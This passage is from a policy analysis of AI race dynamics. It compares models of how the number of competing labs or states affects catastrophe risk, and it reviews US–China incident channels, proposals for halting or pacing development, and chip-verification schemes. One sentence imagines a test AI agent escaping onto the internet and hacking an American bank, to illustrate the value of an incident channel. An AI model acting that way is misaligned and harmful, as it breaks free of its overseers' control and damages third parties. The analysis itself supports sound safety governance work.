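The critical number also matters for chip deals. Extra resources for every firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they can still lower the risk of catastrophe, because developers can also do more safety work. Above the critical number, extra resources raise the risk. More chips for an existing developer may therefore be safer than the same chips for a new one.

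Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much each additional laboratory adds to the risk. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research but lowers the laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. The laboratory also bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

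| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two labs** | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| **Three labs** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Four or five labs** | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |
| **Three labs, arriving first matters half as much** | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| **Three labs under one common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

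The 75% figure is an input that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to reproduce with three labs. The model's results are the differences between the rows. A third lab adds 22 percentage points to the risk, a fourth adds six and a fifth adds nothing, because by then all the labs are at full speed. The risk is also slightly lower with three labs in a milder contest than with two in the standard one.

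These figures assume that each newcomer has as much compute as the others and that the total hazard at a given speed does not grow with the number of labs. Gan also tried giving every lab a fixed hazard of its own. In that version, labs do not necessarily race harder as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case he calculated, from one lab to five.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, however, rivals match only part of that slowdown, so one cautious lab achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab.

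### When racing and pacing are equilibria

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment and react to each other. The campaign to pace frontier development prompted their paper, and they think its results might also apply to the United States and China.

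Each firm advances its capability at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a steady speed g, slower than a racing firm. Pacing means advancing together with the threshold. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the hazard is the rate at which it then strikes. A firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate β.

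The simplest case has the same hazard at any distance above the threshold. Two cutoffs then decide the outcome:

- **Only racing is an equilibrium** if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). Racing firms gain 1 − g more capability per period than pacing firms, so when both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). That extra growth outweighs the danger.
- **Both racing and pacing are equilibria** if the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Both firms would do better if both paced. But a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α, which is more than the safety is worth to it. Each therefore does what it expects the other to do.
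- **Only pacing is an equilibrium** if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. The leader then gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard equivalent to 0.9, which falls between them. Against a rival that will race regardless, a leader does only about 1.5% worse by slowing down than by racing, but that is enough to make it race. Faster safety progress helps because a firm then gains less by running ahead of it. Raising g to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2.

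Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, before a rival can see a firm's progress. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps even if the rival then races forever, so in the middle range pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. For the numbers above, the lag can be about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6, because a more dangerous race makes cheating less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator in each company could shorten the lag.

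This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information raises the risk, but the two papers are about different kinds of information. Knowing how strong a rival is can lead a team to take more risks. Seeing whether a rival has slowed down lets a firm slow down in response, which is impossible in a model where everyone chooses once.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, supports this. It assumes that a firm that stops cannot restart. If each firm sees immediately when another stops, there is a limit to how far they will push the technology, and this holds for any number of firms. If they find out slowly, they may never stop. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that its rival is rational and not a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Better monitoring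 does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

### Whether a worse catastrophe would stop the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that states would not hold back from deploying AGI, however bad the possible disaster. He models two states deciding whether to deploy first. The first to deploy pays a cost and wins a prize if the AI is safe. If not, both states suffer the same loss.

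Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each state 100, and the loser of the race gets nothing. Each state's expected loss from disaster is 20 whether it or its rival deploys, so this loss doesn't affect its choice. A state will therefore deploy first if 80% of the prize exceeds 10, which means a prize above 12.5. But it can expect to gain only if the prize exceeds 37.5. Between those values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", states deploy even though they expect to lose. If a disaster would cost 200, the upper limit rises to 62.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the region.

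Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racer wins, or to pause and develop it safely. For equally strong states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once it is almost nine times as bad, a state should pause even if its rival races. Between these two thresholds, both states prefer a mutual pause but need to trust each other, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range.

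These figures change if one state has a lead. A state that would win 88% of the time when both behave alike prefers a mutual pause however bad losing control would be. The other state will join the pause only if losing control is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good.

The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In Tan's model, the danger stays the same when a state holds back, because its rival deploys an equally unsafe system. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause makes the winner's AI safe. Tan says he is describing a race already under way, in which each state expects the other to accelerate. His warning is fair for the last weeks before deployment, but his result does not show that the size of a catastrophe is irrelevant years earlier, when a rival still has time to see a pause and join it.

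Both papers support making defeat less damaging. If the losing state in Tan's example received 40% of the prize, neither state would deploy first until the prize reached 62.5, where the two together break even. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller winner's advantage makes a pause stable even when losing control would do less harm. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. Governments that agreed would have less reason to race.

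Distrust of a rival's AI makes a state more willing to deploy first. If a state in Tan's example thinks its own AI is 80% safe and its rival's only 70%, going first appears to save it an expected loss of 10. That offsets the whole downside of deployment, so the state will deploy for any prize, however small.

### Two hostile blocs or several milder rivals

A bloc-structured landscape has fewer competitors than a multipolar one, but they are likely to be more hostile and more secretive. In the simplest case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Two blocs with full enmity are therefore as dangerous as four developers with an enmity of 0.5. Five developers would be safer than two blocs only if their average enmity were less than 40% of the enmity between the blocs.

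That condition is hard to meet, because the United States and China would be two of the five, and Mistral's success would not make the United States trust China. But a world with several AI powers could still make coming second less damaging, for example if a French or Japanese company was likely to sell its best model to everyone. Judging by Gan's figures, a milder contest can offset the added risk from a third competitor.

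Hostility alone may not prevent restraint between blocs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a constant hazard, pacing becomes possible at lower levels of danger when a rival's progress hurts more (a larger β), because two racing firms then cancel more of each other's gains and racing together is worth less. Secrecy is the greater obstacle. Two blocs that screened each other's researchers and kept their best models internal for longer would lengthen the lag that makes cheating worthwhile. They would also be less likely to share safety methods, and sharing them would signal that a state does not want a race, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

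Spreading compute creates its own risk by making rivals more equal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and if the leader pauses, it needs 12 months to catch up. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from secretly breaking an agreed pause would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Selling chips to a middle power would not close the gap between the United States and China, but it could leave the leader with more rivals close enough to catch it.

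In these models, the concentrated landscape is the safest, provided that relations between Washington and Beijing are no worse than they would be between blocs. Like the bloc-structured landscape, it has two developers, but it lacks the extra hostility that exclusive alliances might bring. Even so, in Gan's two-country model, some rules that make the leader's own development safer raise the global risk if the follower races, because the follower catches up when both have very capable systems.

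### Competitors as single actors

All of these models treat each competitor as one decision-maker, and none includes alliances. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for example, has two primary actors, the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments also make strategic choices in domestic politics, where a party facing an election every four years may favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest.

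Counting countries also leaves out competition between companies in the same country. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and one Chinese developer are already at least four competitors. In Gan's calibration, four labs already run at full speed, and adding a fifth changes nothing. If that is right, a new developer in Paris or Abu Dhabi would matter much less than the move from two countries to three suggests. By the same reasoning, a bloc would reduce the number of competitors only if its leader could make its own companies act together.

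Alliances would also affect developers' reasons to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, but an American developer might not mind much if a Japanese one came first. Some of what it gained by taking risks would come at an ally's expense, so it would have less reason to take them. An allied newcomer should therefore add less danger than the formula implies.

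Every competitor in the models also chooses its own speed. A Japanese developer that depends on American chips could not, because the United States could refuse the next shipment. The United States could therefore impose something like Gan's common rule within its own group. That rule lowers the risk from 75% to 6% when it binds every lab, but the American version would not bind China, and the United States might instead use its power over allies to keep its own companies ahead.

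In Tan's model, sharing the benefits of AI reduces the fear of losing. Allies can share these benefits with each other, but a bloc would not share them with the rival whose fear drives the race.

Finally, the models barely cover war and misuse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would increase nuclear instability. Alliances could add to the danger, because a promise to defend a partner could turn an attack like Iran's on data centres in the Gulf into a war between larger powers. Misuse depends more on the least careful developer than on the average one. Each additional developer gives criminal groups and hostile governments another place to steal a dangerous model from, even if the developers are on friendly terms with each other.

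## Which safety agreements each landscape allows

In the race models, a rule for every laboratory lowers the risk far more than one cautious laboratory can. No such rule exists yet. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and many people who build frontier models want governments to go further. Whether governments can depends partly on how many would have to agree and on whether they could catch and punish cheating.

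### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The US kept chip export controls out of those talks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Later that week Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both plans and said the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

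Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. Suppose an AI agent that a Shanghai company is testing escapes onto the internet and breaks into an American bank. American officials might take this for a state attack and retaliate. A prompt warning from Beijing would give them another explanation, but it would help only if they believed it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, want the two governments to get used to these conversations before they need them.

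The two governments have published few details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify an alert or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), officials still had not said in mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. It is also unclear whether the dialogue met by November as planned.

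Even a well-run channel would carry only what the sender chose to report, so neither government could use it to find out how fast the other's laboratories were moving. A pacing agreement would need that information. Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This plan is more promising because governments that tested models the same way could later compare results.

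### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump still said he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good.

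Bessent reported the only specific result the next day, when he told a television interviewer that the two leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI. This could matter a great deal in a crisis, but it does not limit what a civilian laboratory may build. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

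Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen that day for the first three-way summit of its kind. Their joint declaration does not mention AI. Its four points, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials, and nuclear weapons. The leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation but set no date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

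The point about immunity could still affect AI. The three presidents called state consent a principle "of paramount importance" and warned the International Criminal Court "and other similar bodies" not to abuse their jurisdiction. Governments that think this way are unlikely to accept an AI agency that could inspect a laboratory without their permission, though they might accept one whose powers they could withdraw.

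Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten its controls on chips and rented compute. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the curbs would test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the laboratories' staff and leaders have proposed

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They argue that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for slowing down together. They ask the US government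 to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The signatories do not call for a pause, which helps explain how people who run competing companies could all sign. They also don't name the countries that would take part. Their request to Washington suits a concentrated or bloc-structured landscape, where one government can influence most of the leading developers. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved.

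Two laboratories have since begun to discuss limits. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported. Their colleague Jakub Pachocki suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but objected that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A laboratory could keep to the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

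Kaplan's objection matters even more for a treaty between rivals. Inspectors can count chips from outside a laboratory, but they need access to a model to measure its predictions or test its skills. Two American companies might give the same evaluator that access, but Moonshot AI in Beijing would have less reason to trust an evaluator chosen by OpenAI and Anthropic. If Chinese companies didn't join, a limit on American companies would mostly help the Chinese ones catch up.

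### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed plan for a binding agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose to halt the most dangerous AI development until researchers can do it safely, which they think might take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

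The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and would at first be its only members. They could later admit powerful states or states with particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands, home of ASML, would be an obvious candidate. Scher and colleagues want the council to stay small so that it can change the rules quickly, but they want as many countries as possible to accept those rules.

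They justify wide membership with two estimates. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would reach the same point, probably within a couple of years. The council would therefore offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It could impose sanctions on states that refused, restrict their supply of chips and chipmaking equipment and, if necessary, disrupt a forbidden project.

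The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The time that different clusters would need for a training run explains why this limit is so low. The table assumes that a run uses 35% of the chips' capacity and that each newer chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s.

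| Cluster | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| **16 H100s** (the draft's limit outside monitored sites) | 21 days | 5.7 years |
| **760 H100s** (about the threshold in the US rule on renting to Chinese companies) | 10 hours | 44 days |
| **35,000 newer chips** (G42's first licence) | 5 minutes | 9 hours |

Sixteen chips would take years to finish a forbidden training run, but G42 could finish one overnight. Annual inspections would be useless against a run that short, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access until engineers have built tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

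The agreement protects the right of the United States and China to gather their own evidence, because neither would trust the other's word or rely entirely on a new agency. Their intelligence services would use chip sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to find existing chips, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, since these could make a small training run dangerous. This restriction would be much harder to verify, because chips are bulky and come from a few factories, while researchers can share an algorithm in conversation.

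Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the council could become a tool for authoritarian governments. They also concede that the political will does not exist. The ban would start at 10^24 operations, so it would cover new training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's, which Epoch AI estimates used about four times that much. No government has proposed anything nearly as strict.

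### An agency, a chip treaty and an allied project

The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield prefers to build up from national regulation. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he starts with governments that require companies to report large training runs and open their data centres to audits. He then describes three international institutions that governments and companies would have a strong reason to take part in, because participation brings access to advanced chips.

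An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor whether national rules met a common standard, promote research and share the benefits of AI. It could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, which would evaluate models together before anyone tried international inspections.

A Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency some force, much as the NPT does for nuclear inspectors. Countries could import the best chips only if they met the agency's safeguards. Suppliers would record each chip in a registry under a unique ID, track it from owner to owner, and audit a random sample of chips. Belfield points out that chip suppliers are easier to organise than nuclear ones. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of goods with both civilian and military uses has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps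 in the AI supply chain have one to three.

Belfield's remaining institution is a frontier project that the United States would run with its allies and with companies. It would start as a pilot and eventually absorb its members' other frontier projects at a few secure sites. Belfield thinks it would be safer and more legitimate than projects run by one company or one country. It could reduce racing among the members. But he leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of its five phases, and by then China would have watched its rivals merge their laboratories for years. Beijing seems unlikely to regard that as the "non-adversarial" project he describes.

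The security terms of the chip deals already contain part of the Secure Chips Agreement. Even without a treaty, the Commerce Department could also require the next buyer to regulate what its national company trains. But the United States alone would set that condition, and it could drop it whenever a customer offered enough money.

All three institutions assume that frontier models will need ever larger training runs, and that assumption has not held up well. Belfield expected runs of perhaps 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, which would leave regulators with only five to ten very large companies to watch. He warned that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved enough to change this. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than a two-thousandth of the computation he expected for 2030, so an agency that looked only for the largest runs would miss some frontier models.

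### The three landscapes compared

Each design works best with a particular number of developers and a particular kind of tie between countries.

| | Concentrated | Bloc-structured | Multipolar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parties that must agree** | Two governments | Two leaders, who then commit their members | Every independent developer |
| **Who can verify** | Each government checks the other, perhaps with neutral inspectors | Each leader inside its own bloc, with little access to the other | An international agency or developers that both sides trust |
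| **Who can withhold chips** | The United States, though with less effect on China | Each leader from its own members | Chip-supplying countries, if they act together |
| **Who gains by staying out** | A third country that hosts laboratories escaping the rules | A country outside both blocs that rents compute to either | Any developer that keeps training while the others stop |
| **Design it suits** | MIRI's US–China halt | Belfield's allied project, or a chip agreement without China | An International AI Agency |

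If the frontier is concentrated, an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly every leading developer, and the two governments already have the beginnings of an incident channel. Washington could also press third countries to comply by refusing them chips. But the United States, which has the most power to enforce an agreement, also has the most to lose from one. China has long rejected three-way talks on cutting nuclear arsenals because its own is smaller than the American and Russian ones. In AI, the leader has more reason to resist limits, because an equal cap would set it back more than the follower. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

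Threatening to withhold American chips also gives Washington less leverage over China than over the Gulf, because China buys few of them. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they may buy, as they tried to build up their own suppliers. Washington could offer better chips as a reward for accepting limits, but it kept export controls out of the September talks. If the United States cheated, China could restrict the supply of refined rare earths, which the two governments were still discussing at the September summit.

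Third countries would have little say in a two-power deal. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, criticized the Shenzhen declaration, saying "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." He was talking about international courts, but a French or Emirati minister might feel similarly about a cap set by Washington and Beijing. That resentment would matter most in countries with enough chips to shelter a laboratory from the cap.

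Rival blocs could bring more countries into an agreement quickly. The United States could write a reporting rule for large training runs into every export licence, and its bloc's members and customers would have to follow it. The November controls reached data centres worldwide this way, without a vote by any ally. Hostile blocs can also make deals, as Washington and Moscow did over the NPT. A strong group of partners might even push a rival to negotiate. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Trump wanted AI talks because China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. These sources had good reason to flatter Beijing, but the idea is not absurd.

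Distrust is the main argument against this route. American officials accuse Chinese models of being used in cyberattacks, and Chinese officials describe America's AI alliance as a closed circle. Each country would suspect the other's data-centre inspectors of spying. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts still see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses, such as cybersecurity. Beijing might also fail to deliver its side of a deal, because it gives its models away and has asked little of its partners, so it could not easily make Kazakhstan or Pakistan obey a training limit. Washington could bind its customers much more tightly, and Beijing might reasonably call the deal unequal.

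Supporters of a multipolar landscape hope that independent developers would mediate between the superpowers, because they would understand frontier training well enough to inspect it and neither superpower could order them to approve a result. Many middle powers already have some of this expertise. Belfield lists Britain, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany and Italy among the members of the network of AI safety institutes. But the United States was also a founding member and China was not, so Beijing would probably not accept the network as neutral.

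A mediator does not need its own frontier model. Singapore, where American and Chinese companies both do research, could host inspectors in a concentrated landscape, and it would have less to gain from the outcome than a competitor. A new developer might refuse any limit that fixed its place behind the leaders, as China does with nuclear arms. Even simple arrangements get harder as the number of developers grows. Two developers need one incident line between them, while five need ten, unless they trust a common office to pass on warnings. An agreement to stop development would also require each of the five to believe that the other four had stopped.

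Countries that supply chipmaking goods could make a multipolar agreement enforceable. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States all refused to supply a developer that broke the rules, it would fall behind within a few chip generations. This applies to American developers too, and American licence rules would not restrain them if Washington decided to cheat. However, the other suppliers would then have to act against the United States, their main protector, and the Dutch and South Koreans have so far restricted sales mostly at American request.

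### Customer checks as a start on verification

An inspector needs to know where the chips are, who is using them and for what. The Gulf deals already produce much of this information through their customer checks and G42's Common Operating Picture. If G42's system also recorded how many operations each job used, it could flag any training run that crossed an agreed limit.

Today's checks, however, are meant to find Chinese customers, so an approved American company could pass them all while training a model that a safety agreement banned. Officials would have to check what customers use the computing power for as well as who they are. That is harder with reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which looks rather like serving the public.

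The present system also reports only to the United States. Beijing would not accept an American assurance that nobody in Abu Dhabi was training a forbidden model, and it would ask to monitor Microsoft's data centres in Virginia in the same way. American companies would be reluctant to show their customers' work to a foreign inspector.

Belfield describes a way to share less. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip was in use but nothing about the calculation. Suppose G42 diverted 350 of its first 35,000 chips (1%) and these never answered. Challenging 300 random chips would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). The 350 chips would need about 38 days to reach 10^24 operations, so monthly checks would probably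 expose the run before it finished.

A chip registry that Nvidia and TSMC helped to compile could cover most of the Gulf's hardware, since those companies know what they have sold and shipped. It would not cover smuggled chips or those Huawei makes in China unless Beijing opened its own records. The deals therefore make it easier to verify the behaviour of America's partners than that of its main rival.

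### Data centres in more countries

Spreading chips around the world gives inspectors more places to visit, but the number of sites matters less than who runs them. American companies would control most of the chips in the planned Gulf data centres, and Washington could order those companies to open their records in Doha as well as in Ohio. If a national company runs a cluster for itself, inspectors also need the agreement of that company's government, which can refuse. In either case, inspectors need the host country's permission to enter. A Chinese team would need permission from both Qatar and the United States to inspect an American-run site in Qatar.

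Large sites are easy to find, but smaller ones are much harder. A gigawatt campus shows up in satellite images and on the power grid, and newspapers have reported on the one in Abu Dhabi. In the review of 775 data centres outside the United States, the researchers could not identify the operator of 53% of the projects. Official inspectors would have better access, but they would be looking for clusters far smaller than most in the review, some with as few as sixteen H100s, which fit in two standard servers.

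Scher and colleagues would deal with this by moving chips into fewer, monitored places. The chips-for-capital deals are spreading chips out instead, and each new host has paid for its data centre and expects to use it. Even a willing government may be unable to admit inspectors. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, an inspector could not easily have told which of the missing chips had burned and which had been taken elsewhere. In peacetime, a government could blame missing chips on an accounting error.

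The strictest limits would be easier to enforce if governments agreed on them before the chips spread. Qatar's shipments run to 2028, and the UAE has no published ceiling. A registry that began now could record each chip as it left the factory, which is much cheaper than searching 100 countries for it later. Washington could require this in its licences without Chinese consent. Even if the two governments never signed anything, the registry would show where smuggled chips had gone missing.
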